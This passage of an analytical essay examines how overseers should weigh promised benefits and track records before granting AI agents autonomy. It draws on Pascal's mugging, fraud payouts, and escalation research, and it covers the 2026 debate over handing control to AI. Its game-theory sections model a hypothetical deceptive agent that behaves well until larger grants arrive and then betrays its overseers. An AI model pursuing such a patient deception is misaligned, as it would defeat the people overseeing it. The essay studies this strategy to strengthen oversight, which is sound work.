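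The overseer can solve the problem with *B* only if her credence, or degree of belief, falls fast enough as unsupported promises grow. Suppose she gives a promise of 100 a 20% chance and halves her credence each time the promise grows tenfold. She refuses at 100, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5. At 1,000 her credence is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.091, so she approves. Once *B* is much larger than *L*, her credence has to fall about tenfold for each tenfold increase in the promise to keep the decision the same.

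She shouldn't lower her credence just to get the answer she wants, but she has good reason to lower it, because large benefits are rarer than small ones and a large promise is no harder to make. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests for more autonomy, suppose the agent could save a year in 100 of the projects, and each of those requests includes that promise. A tenth of the other 9,900 requests also promise a year, because someone was careless or wanted approval. That makes 990 false promises and 100 true ones, so a promise of a year has about a 9% chance of being true.

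Now suppose that only one of the 10,000 projects could save ten years, and that a tenth of the others again come with the same promise. The chance that the promise is true drops to about 0.1%. The promise is ten times as large but about ninety times less likely to be true, so it is worth less than the smaller one. These figures are invented, but an organisation that kept records of past requests could replace them with real ones. If a request comes with a calculation that an outsider has checked, that rules out most of the empty promises, and the rest can become more credible however large the benefit is.

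The table also keeps the possible loss, *L*, at 100, which favours the proposer because bigger promises tend to come with bigger requests. An agent that offers to save a year may ask to work unsupervised at night, while one that offers to save ten may ask to run the whole research programme. If the possible loss grows in proportion to the promised benefit, the threshold doesn't fall.

### Pascal's mugging

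Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Yudkowsky's 2007 description, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill more people than anyone could count. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued for betting on the existence of God, to hand over his wallet in return for a great reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to deliver, but the mugger raises the promised reward until Pascal, by his own arithmetic, ought to hand over the wallet.

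A natural response is to believe bigger claims less, but this is hard to build into a general theory of probability. One popular approach gives lower probability to claims that take longer to describe, but a mugger can describe an enormous payoff with a few symbols. Each extra symbol lowers the probability a little and makes the payoff vastly larger, so expected value still favors accepting the offer.

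The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability that one person can decide the fate of many others in proportion to their number, because very few people in such a large group can be in that position. Some philosophers instead limit how good or bad any outcome can be, but this implies that past some point saving another billion lives adds almost nothing. Others ignore probabilities below some cut-off, which means ignoring small chances of disaster that may add up over many decisions.

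The laboratory's overseer has an easier decision than Pascal. A disease has a finite number of patients, so the value of a year's head start is limited, and if she works out that limit she can reject any promise that exceeds it. She can also say no today, ask for evidence and decide next month. Promises about what AI far beyond human ability might do, such as ending all disease, have no obvious limit and offer much less to check in advance. In those respects they resemble the mugger's offer, even when the people making them are sincere and possibly right.

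### When the benefits are real

An overseer who took all this seriously could easily become too stubborn, because AI has already delivered large benefits. In November 2026 Anthropic had a breakthrough on what the news site Axios called a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same month, lists faster scientific discovery and help finding treatments for diseases as benefits of AI.

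Refusal can also lead to deaths. Fortune (2025) reports that the father of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. At those rates, delaying the better treatment leaves about 45 more people uncured out of every 100 who fall ill during the delay. An overseer who followed Wood's advice to consumers to think only about the risk would turn down real treatments as well as imaginary ones.

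The threshold already accounts for these patients, because *B* is both what they gain if the laboratory rightly approves and what they lose if it wrongly refuses. Adding that loss as a further reason to approve would count it twice.

Past success gives an overseer a reason to find the AI's promises more believable. Suppose AI improves until 1,000 of those 10,000 projects could really save a year, instead of 100. If a tenth of the other 9,000 still falsely promise to save a year, such a promise now has about a 53% chance of being true, and an overseer who stayed at 9% would be making a serious mistake. But success also makes false promises easier to believe, and probably more common. If half of those 9,000 projects start promising a year, the chance falls back to about 18%.

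People also obtained the earlier benefits while checking the AI's work. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without trusting its author, and a new drug goes through clinical trials no matter where the idea came from. These successes are strong evidence that AI can be extremely useful with such checks, but weaker evidence that it would be more useful without them.

An independent measurement of the time an agent saves changes the decision more than a general record of success does. The laboratory could let the agent run a short list of harmless experiments overnight for two months, and ask someone outside the project to compare finishing times with those of similar supervised work. Suppose misplaced trust would set the laboratory back ten weeks. If the agent would save the promised 52 weeks, approving the request is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is trustworthy exceeds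 10/62, or 16%. If the trial suggests a saving of only three weeks, that probability must exceed 10/13, or 77%.

If the trial supports the full 52 weeks, the threshold stays at 16%, but the agent and its vendor can no longer lower it by promising two years. Because the benefit is now established, *q* becomes the probability that the agent will behave as intended once it has the wider permission, and the time saved is almost no evidence of that. Somebody still has to estimate *q* and *L*, preferably without seeing the benefit.

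Someone other than the agent has to measure the time savings. If the agent wrote the analysis, the overseer is back to trusting the agent. The result also applies only to the kind of work in the trial. Two months of harmless experiments are weak evidence of how the agent would behave with patient records or an open purchasing account.

### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

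In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should grant far more autonomy by handing decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

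By her account, Amodei and others think it would be irrational, or even unethical, for people to keep control once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than they can. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, or not at all, if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills quoted a February interview in which Amodei favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but said society would need time to adapt. She also quoted him saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

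Rival executives had already spoken against a handover to AI, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report.

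Amodei also objected that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs people and one that completes a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used that month about a gradual handover. He described his view as "mixed" on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish. He thought automation could save lives but might need limits, especially where AI builds the next AI systems. He accused some unnamed rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

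Observers disagree about how well Amodei's denial fits his record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. His *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses a coding agent already leaves some decisions to it. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

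The February remark and the November denial are compatible if "life-critical" decisions are tasks. Braking a car is clearly a task. Deciding which patients get a scarce treatment is harder to classify, because a hospital could treat it as a calculation or as a question of who has the right to choose.

Amodei treats promised benefits differently on each side of that line. For a task, he is willing to weigh lives saved against risks, much as in the threshold calculation. For government, he rules that calculation out, so no value of *B* is large enough. He compares the question with autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

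In the case for handover that Mills describes, the AI must "demonstrably" do better. Self-driving cars can meet that condition, because investigators can count crashes and a city can take the cars off its roads. But that evidence covers only driving, so overseers who used it to justify giving an AI authority over society would be relying on a promised benefit rather than a measured one. The loss from misplaced trust would also grow at least as much as the benefit.

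Some supporters of handover rely more on trustworthiness than on benefits. The writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander on what to do with a godlike AI if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it really had the values they intended: "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". If *q* is close to 1, even a modest benefit is enough to favor handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could determine that an AI is fully aligned, and where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes the first question hard to answer, and the second would remain even if the AI were perfectly trustworthy.

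Teslo also describes a man who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he thinks it would be much better than everyone dying. This argument works by making refusal look terrible. Suppose refusing brings a loss *R* instead of leaving things as they are. Under the rule, overseers then approve when *q* exceeds (*L* − *R*)/(*B* + *L*). With *B* and *L* both at 100, an *R* of 80 cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and once *R* is larger than *L*, they approve at any probability. An unsupported warning therefore needs the same scrutiny as an unsupported promise, although his may be correct.

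Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this sense of inevitability is widespread. In an October lecture at Harvard, he said the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

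Opponents of handover also promise benefits. In their statement of November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that people must stay in control, and also that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing treatments and discoveries as part of their case. They ask less of the public than a handover would require, but the public would still be accepting a risk in return for benefits that are partly measured and partly promised.

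## How small early successes build credibility

An overseer who doubts a large promise can ask for a demonstration at low stakes. The laboratory, for example, could let its agent run a few harmless experiments overnight. Many fraud victims take the same precaution by putting in a little money first, and the fraudster makes sure that it goes well. Such a small win, an early success at low stakes, makes the other party seem trustworthy at high stakes.

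### Early payouts in fraud

The first investment in a romance-baiting scam is usually an amount the victim can afford to lose. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims, whose first investments ranged from $20 to $125. The fake trading platform showed all of them a gain of two to five times their money. One victim put in $25, saw it grow to $100 as the scammer had predicted, and took the money out as a gift card. Each of the 26 went on to invest at least $3,500.

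Only three of the 26 reported withdrawing anything at this stage, although Gressel and colleagues describe early withdrawals as common. Most of the others relied on an on-screen figure that the scammer controlled. Some had checked what they could. One noticed that the platform's stock and bitcoin prices matched the real market. Another saw the scammer on a video call, wearing the dress from a photo she had sent earlier that day. The checks were sound, but they confirmed only things that a fraudster can easily get right.

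Blockchain records suggest that scammers make real payouts on a large scale. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced money through addresses that victims had reported. They found that scam networks made 98,682 transfers a year of less than $10,000 each to accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges from 2021 to 2023. They treat these as potential inducement payments, which encourage a victim to send more. The amounts cluster at round numbers such as $100, $200 and $500. About a third of the transfers went to exchanges that Americans can use. The records don't show who owned each account, so some transfers probably had other purposes.

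These payouts cost the fraudsters little. In the main trace, accounts that received less than $10,000 took in $102 million altogether, about 3% of the $3.2 billion that reached the reported addresses from exchanges. Gains that exist only on the platform cost them nothing. One victim in Oak and Shafiq's study had $500 in an account when an investment with a $1,000 minimum came up, so the scammer offered to lend the rest, and another $500 appeared in the balance.

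In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays early investors with money from later ones and calls the payments profits. In 1920, Charles Ponzi promised Bostonians a 50% profit in 45 days, and for some months he paid it. Bernard Madoff met his clients' withdrawals for decades, until requests in late 2008 exceeded the money he had left. Hearing about such payouts from friends and relatives also persuades people who haven't invested yet. Similarly, a laboratory might approve an agent because it worked well at another.

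Those early investors did get their money, and a sceptic who tried a small withdrawal would have got it too. A test like this can't distinguish an honest business from a fraud that can afford to pass it.

### When a deceiver stops behaving well

Economists have studied when a dishonest partner benefits from behaving honestly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the same things as the person taking the advice, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy has a reason to give accurate and useful advice while little is at stake, because each good tip makes the next one more believable. Once enough is at stake, the enemy lies and gives up a good reputation.

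A simplified version of the condition needs three quantities. Let *G* be what a deceiver gains by betraying the other party now, and *V* the value of still being trusted in the next period. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, converts next period's value into today's. If betrayal ends all trust, and behaving well brings no reward of its own, the deceiver betrays when

*G* > *δV*

Suppose the research agent is a deceiver and expects three grants of autonomy, a month apart. It would gain 10 by misusing the first (a night of runs with fixed reagents), 40 by misusing the second (a larger budget), and 100 by misusing the third (control of the ordering agent). Let *δ* be 0.9.

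In the third month no bigger opportunity follows, so *V* is zero and the agent betrays. In the second month betrayal would bring 40, but waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the agent behaves. In the first month betrayal would bring 10 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so it behaves then too. The scientist approves the third request because the agent behaved well in the first two months.

Suppose instead that the agent knows the laboratory will never go beyond the second grant. In the second month, it can take 40 now or wait a month to take 40, which is worth only 36 now, so it betrays immediately. The laboratory loses less and discovers the deception sooner. With this discount factor, a deceiver gains nothing by waiting if its opportunities grow by less than about 11% a month. A laboratory that rewards good behaviour with much larger grants may therefore give a deceiver a reason to behave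 well until it receives them.

The result changes if the deceiver also benefits from the trusted work itself. If each month of it brought the agent a benefit of 15, all the future months together would be worth 135 today, and the agent would keep behaving even if it could gain 100 by deceiving. This is how Sobel's theory explains why long-term arrangements can last without a binding contract. The agent has less reason to behave when the arrangement is about to end. If it expects a newer model to replace it next month, it has little future trust to protect, unless it cares what its successor will be able to do.

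Bostrom's treacherous turn is an extreme case, in which the system gains far more from betrayal once nobody can stop it. Neither argument shows that any particular AI system has hidden aims or plans months ahead.

### Starting small to expose a bad partner

Businesses often start small with strangers as a precaution. A shop might order fifty chairs from a new supplier before ordering five thousand. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which each side is unsure about the other. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. They could settle into many patterns, but Watson shows that only starting small survives under a strong condition on how they may renegotiate. Low stakes give a bad partner the chance to betray while it can do little harm.

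The condition for betrayal explains both why starting small can expose a bad partner and why this precaution seems to fail against Sobel's enemy. Starting small exposes a bad partner if *G* is already larger than *δV* at low stakes. A supplier close to bankruptcy will keep the deposit for fifty chairs, because it doesn't expect to be around for the larger order. An impatient partner will do the same, and so will one who doesn't know that a larger order is coming.

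Starting small doesn't protect against a partner who is patient and can see a much bigger opportunity ahead. Romance-baiting syndicates are this patient, and victims in Oak and Shafiq's study had been in contact with the scammer for 3 to 11 months before the conversation turned to investments. A research agent might learn about the larger grants from the laboratory's planning documents, if it can read them.

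Low-stakes trials also reveal incompetence, and overseers don't need to know an agent's motives to detect it. A supplier with bad machinery can't make fifty good chairs for a trial order, even if it hopes to sell five thousand bad ones later. Similarly, an agent that misreads instrument data will misread it during the trial if the trial includes that kind of data.

### What a clean record proves

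Suppose the scientist starts with a 5% suspicion that the research agent is a deceiver. The agent then completes 200 supervised experiments, and every check comes back clean. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now assign:

*P*(deceiver | clean record) = 0.05 × *d* / (0.05 × *d* + 0.95 × *h*)

Here *d* is the chance that a deceiver would produce such a record, and *h* is the chance that an honest agent would. If deceivers and honest agents pass small tasks equally often, *d* equals *h*, the two cancel, and the answer is still 5%, even after 2,000 experiments.

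If a deceiver fails each check 1% of the time and an honest agent never does, *h* is 1 and *d* is 0.99^200, or about 0.134. The probability that the agent is a deceiver falls to about 0.7%. This result depends heavily on the deceiver's failure rate.

| Chance that a deceiver fails each check | Probability of a deceiver after 200 clean tasks | After 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
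| 0.1% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.0002% |

A clean record is evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would probably have behaved differently. Sobel's enemy belongs in the first row while the stakes are low.

An average failure rate can also hide which tasks are informative. Suppose that 193 of the 200 experiments gave the agent nothing to gain by misbehaving, while the other seven gave it access to patient records or the purchasing account. On each of the seven, a deceiver would misuse the access half the time, and the scientist would catch half of the misuse. The deceiver would then have a 25% chance of failing each task and about a 13.3% chance of passing all seven. Those seven tasks are about as informative as 200 tasks with a 1% failure rate, and the scientist could ignore the other 193 without changing her answer.

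A perfect record could even be evidence that an agent is deceptive. If honest agents make a visible mistake in 1% of tasks and careful deceivers never do, 200 tasks without a visible mistake raise the probability that an agent is a deceiver from 5% to about 28%. Nobody has established that deceptive agents would be more careful than honest ones, so this is no reason to distrust good work. But an overseer impressed by a long streak should ask how often a deceiver would have made a visible mistake in the same tasks.

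The same reasoning applies when fraud victims test a platform by withdrawing money. A successful $100 withdrawal is weak evidence that the platform is honest, because a fraudster will pay $100 to receive $10,000 later. Asking for the whole balance is a much better test, because paying it out would leave a fraudster with no profit. When victims in Oak and Shafiq's study tried to take their money out, the platforms told 16 of them to pay fees or taxes first. One platform told a victim with a displayed balance of $250,000 that 30% was due in tax and couldn't be deducted from the account.

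The laboratory can't easily copy that test. A victim loses nothing by asking for a full withdrawal, but the closest equivalent in the laboratory would be to give the agent control of the ordering system and see what it does. A simulated ordering system would be safer, as long as the agent couldn't tell it was simulated.

### How checking weakens after good performance

These calculations assume that the scientist keeps checking as carefully as she did on the first day, but people often become less careful. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely than its possible failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for a while. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites earlier research showing that people watch automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

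Complacency also makes the record weaker evidence. Suppose the scientist gets used to good results and catches only a tenth of any misuse instead of half. A deceiver would then fail each of the seven revealing checks 5% of the time instead of 25%. Seven clean results would lower her suspicion from 5% to only 3.5%, although the record would look the same.

Coding agents provide the best data on how people extend trust because these agents ask for permission so often. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of the difference may be due to settings, because the product asked for approval of every action by default and new users may not have changed that yet. People who never came to trust the agent may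 also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Their length rose smoothly. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests several causes, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

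Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is plausible, and watching is probably a better use of attention for many tasks. But the user has to notice the problem while the agent is working, and an overseer who is asleep during the night runs can't do that.

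Approving each step isn't necessarily safer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for routine commands, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. To test whether people were reading the prompts, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

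The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low for a command the study's designers considered obviously dangerous.

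Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. People reject plans partly as a matter of taste, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they read plans more closely, but it does suggest that they haven't simply stopped paying attention to the agent.

Many users also grant permission in bulk. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule allowing some kinds of command to run without a permission prompt. Such rules can be broader than they sound. For instance, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do nearly anything a program can do.

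### Careful users can still miss what matters

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about the code that agents write and the actions they take while writing it. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code. The scientist could make the same mistake by studying every experimental result closely but paying little attention to which databases the agent opened.

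Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users of agents are likely both to hear about more incidents and to face more approval prompts, so awareness probably didn't make developers careless, though a survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Either way, awareness wasn't enough to ensure that developers checked closely.

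Users do object when they can see that something is wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of their prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent was writing all the code. Yet that code introduced security vulnerabilities at roughly 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, though the projects may have differed in other ways. A user who regularly corrects visible mistakes, such as a misplaced button, can still miss a security hole.

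Some developers are building agents that adjust their own autonomy based on how users respond to them. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records which commands a user approves or rejects, and how the user edits its proposals and corrects its plans. It then uses this history to decide how often to ask for help. This could prevent many pointless interruptions, since the agent can learn which commands a user never objects to. But a user who approves nearly everything out of habit would teach it to ask less often, even though those approvals are weak evidence that the actions were safe. No controlled user study has tested the prototype yet.

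### When a track record is the best evidence

Track records are still useful despite these problems. Two hundred completed experiments at least show what the agent did. The scientist has to judge the agent somehow, and the alternatives are often worse. The vendor wants to sell the agent, and people who judge honesty by a speaker's manner do barely better than chance.

Completing 200 experiments without an error is very good evidence that the agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes. If it made errors at random in more than 1.5% of experiments, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 200 without one. The scientist can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate on this kind of work is below 1.5%. At 1.5%, she should expect about 15 errors in 1,000 unsupervised experiments, which may be acceptable if each error wastes a few reagents but not if each could start a fire.

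Experience inside Anthropic supports this use of track records. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. That inference is reasonable for the chance of completing a coding task, but the same figures are much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a rare opportunity to misuse its access.

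How much the laboratory can learn from its 200 clean experiments depends on the failure it is worried about.

| Possible failure | Value of a clean supervised record |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes on familiar work | High, and better with more tasks |
| Mistakes on a new kind of work | Low, unless the new work closely resembles the old |
| Misuse by an impatient or clumsy deceiver | High, if some tasks offered a temptation and someone checked |
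| Misuse by a patient deceiver waiting for higher stakes | Almost none |
| A wrong forecast of the benefits | None, unless someone also scored earlier forecasts |

The last row matters for the promise to bring the treatment forward by a year. To learn whether the agent forecasts well, the laboratory would have to write down each prediction when the agent makes it and later compare it with what happened. That record would take longer to build, because a forecast about a project could take a year to test, while an experiment might finish overnight.

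Developers seem to recognise that reliability isn't enough to justify more autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to grant it, developers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their responses. Limiting what an agent can reach protects the laboratory even if the agent's track record has misled everyone, because a deceptive agent could gain less by waiting.

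A track record also describes a particular system. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in the fourth month, the earlier experiments show how a different agent behaved, even if the new one has the same name and writing style. Some of the evidence may still apply, since the laboratory's instruments and procedures haven't changed and the two models may share much of their training. The scientist can find out how much applies by having the new model repeat some of the old tasks under supervision, including the few in which the agent had something to gain.

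## How commitments escalate

Later decisions can go wrong even after an informative trial, because each grant of autonomy changes how people approach the next one. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put in, despite bad signs. Three processes, which people often confuse, can lead the laboratory to escalate.

A scientist who has let the agent run one harmless experiment overnight may find it harder to refuse to let it run experiments for a whole week, because agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The laboratory may continue the night runs because it spent $400,000 on robots for them. This is the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep investing because of money, time or effort they can't recover. The manager who approved the night runs may defend them after a bad month because stopping would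 suggest she had chosen badly.

These processes need different remedies. If the manager were replaced, her successor might not defend her decision but would still know about the $400,000. The scientist's earlier agreement can influence her even if the laboratory has spent nothing and nothing has gone wrong.

### Agreeing to a small request first

For *Compliance without pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked them to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not been called before. Of the women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33% said yes, so doing the small favour probably mattered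 more than promising to do it.

In their second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving in the front garden. Only 17% of people agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving. Among people who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful, 47% agreed, although the topic had changed and a different person made the second request.

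The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they do. A resident who signs a petition concludes that she supports good causes, and then acts accordingly. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) use this explanation to distinguish the effect from sunk costs, since self-image isn't why people keep funding a bad project.

Later experiments found that agreeing to a small request had a much weaker effect on whether people agreed to a larger one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. An overseer who has approved one night of autonomy is therefore only modestly influenced by that decision and can still refuse a week.

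A related sales technique, the low-ball, may be more relevant to promised benefits. A car dealer gets a customer to agree to a discounted price and then removes the discount. Having already decided to buy, the customer is more willing to pay the full price. In the same way, the laboratory might approve night runs because it expects them to save a year, and then learn that they will save only three weeks. The request hasn't grown, but the reason for approving it has almost disappeared. If nobody reconsiders the decision, the laboratory will have accepted an offer it might have refused at the start.

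### Spending more because of past spending

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being the president of an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read about the same rival, but in their scenario the airline had not yet started developing a plane. Only 10 of them (17%) chose to spend $1 million on one.

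Students who had already invested were also more optimistic, giving the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for those who had not invested. An overseer who has already invested in an agent may therefore need a fresh estimate of its benefits as well as a fresh decision.

The gap between 85% and 17% probably overstates the effect of sunk costs. The students with a nearly complete plane could finish it for $1 million, while the others had to build one from scratch. Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the new project to $10 million to check whether a $1 million plane had sounded shoddy, and again only 10 of 60 said yes. But they never offered anyone a plane that somebody else had nearly finished. Some students may reasonably have thought that a complete plane was worth another $1 million, although the rival's better plane makes that doubtful.

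They also tested the effect with real money. A university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half of the season, the groups didn't differ significantly. The study had only 54 people, and if the amount spent drove attendance, the $8 group should have gone less often than the $13 group.

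Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Students imagined having paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and 54% chose the $100 trip although they expected to enjoy it less. But when other students imagined winning both trips free from a radio station, 51% still chose the one worth $100, so the higher price may have made that trip seem better.

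Part of Arkes and Blumer's explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. After a large loss, a further loss hurts less than it would have hurt at the beginning. Suppose that losing an amount *x* feels as bad as −√*x*. A manager whose project has lost 100 feels this as −10. She can stop there, or risk another 100 for a probability *p* of recovering everything. The gamble feels like

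−(1 − *p*) × √200 ≈ −14.1 × (1 − *p*)

This is better than −10 whenever *p* exceeds about 29%. At 30%, the gamble would add 40 to her losses on average, yet it feels better than stopping. A manager who tries to make up for a lost quarter by giving the agent more freedom could be taking a similar gamble.

Arkes and Blumer's other explanation is that people dislike seeming wasteful. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three earlier studies of this aversion and reproduced the results of two. Waste can't be the whole explanation, because in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people were more likely to persist after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing. They also persisted more when a partner had invested the effort, or when they believed their partner could see their decision.

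*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results and provides the best estimate of the effect's size. Larger past spending shifted decisions by 0.50 standard deviations on average, and by 0.44 in decisions about whether to continue a project. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.44 means that a random person with a large past investment would be keener to continue than one with little or none about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

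That average may include other influences, because many experiments also vary how close a project is to completion, and being nearly done can be a good reason to continue. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more.

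Training in economics did not reliably reduce the sunk-cost effect. But Roth and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew the decision's context well did not show the effect, so the scientist's experience might help her more than an economics course would. For projects, the effect was larger when a long time passed between the first and later decisions, so spacing grants of autonomy months apart may do little to weaken it.

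The laboratory's investment may be mostly time, such as the months staff spent learning to work with the agent. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that the effects of past spending are largely consistent across studies, while those of past time vary more. So it is less certain that staff will cling to an agent because they spent months learning to use it.

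### Defending one's own decision

The students in Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment had not really chosen the project. When other students read about it as an outside company's problem, 64% still wanted to finish the plane, and only 5% wanted to start one. So sunk costs can sway people who have no earlier decision of their own to defend. An experiment has to vary who made the original decision to find out what responsibility adds.

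In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company's finance chief. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then read that the funded division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Those whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money. Students in every other condition gave the previously funded division less than $10 million.

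Staw thought people invest more to show that they were right all along. But students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while students who inherited a choice may have disagreed with it. Those who chose could have invested some of the extra money because they already favored the division, not because they needed to defend themselves.

Replications have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in more promising projects. The results of a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt were also mixed, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found "partial support". *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates,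 found that responsibility and bad results both increase escalation, but that escalation can occur without them.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, Sleesman and colleagues regarded escalation as one of the most robust and costly errors organisations make. That can be true even if Staw's effect is small, because escalation has several other causes, including sunk costs. The evidence for responsibility is weaker than the evidence for sunk costs, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the manager who approved a grant will be unable to judge it.

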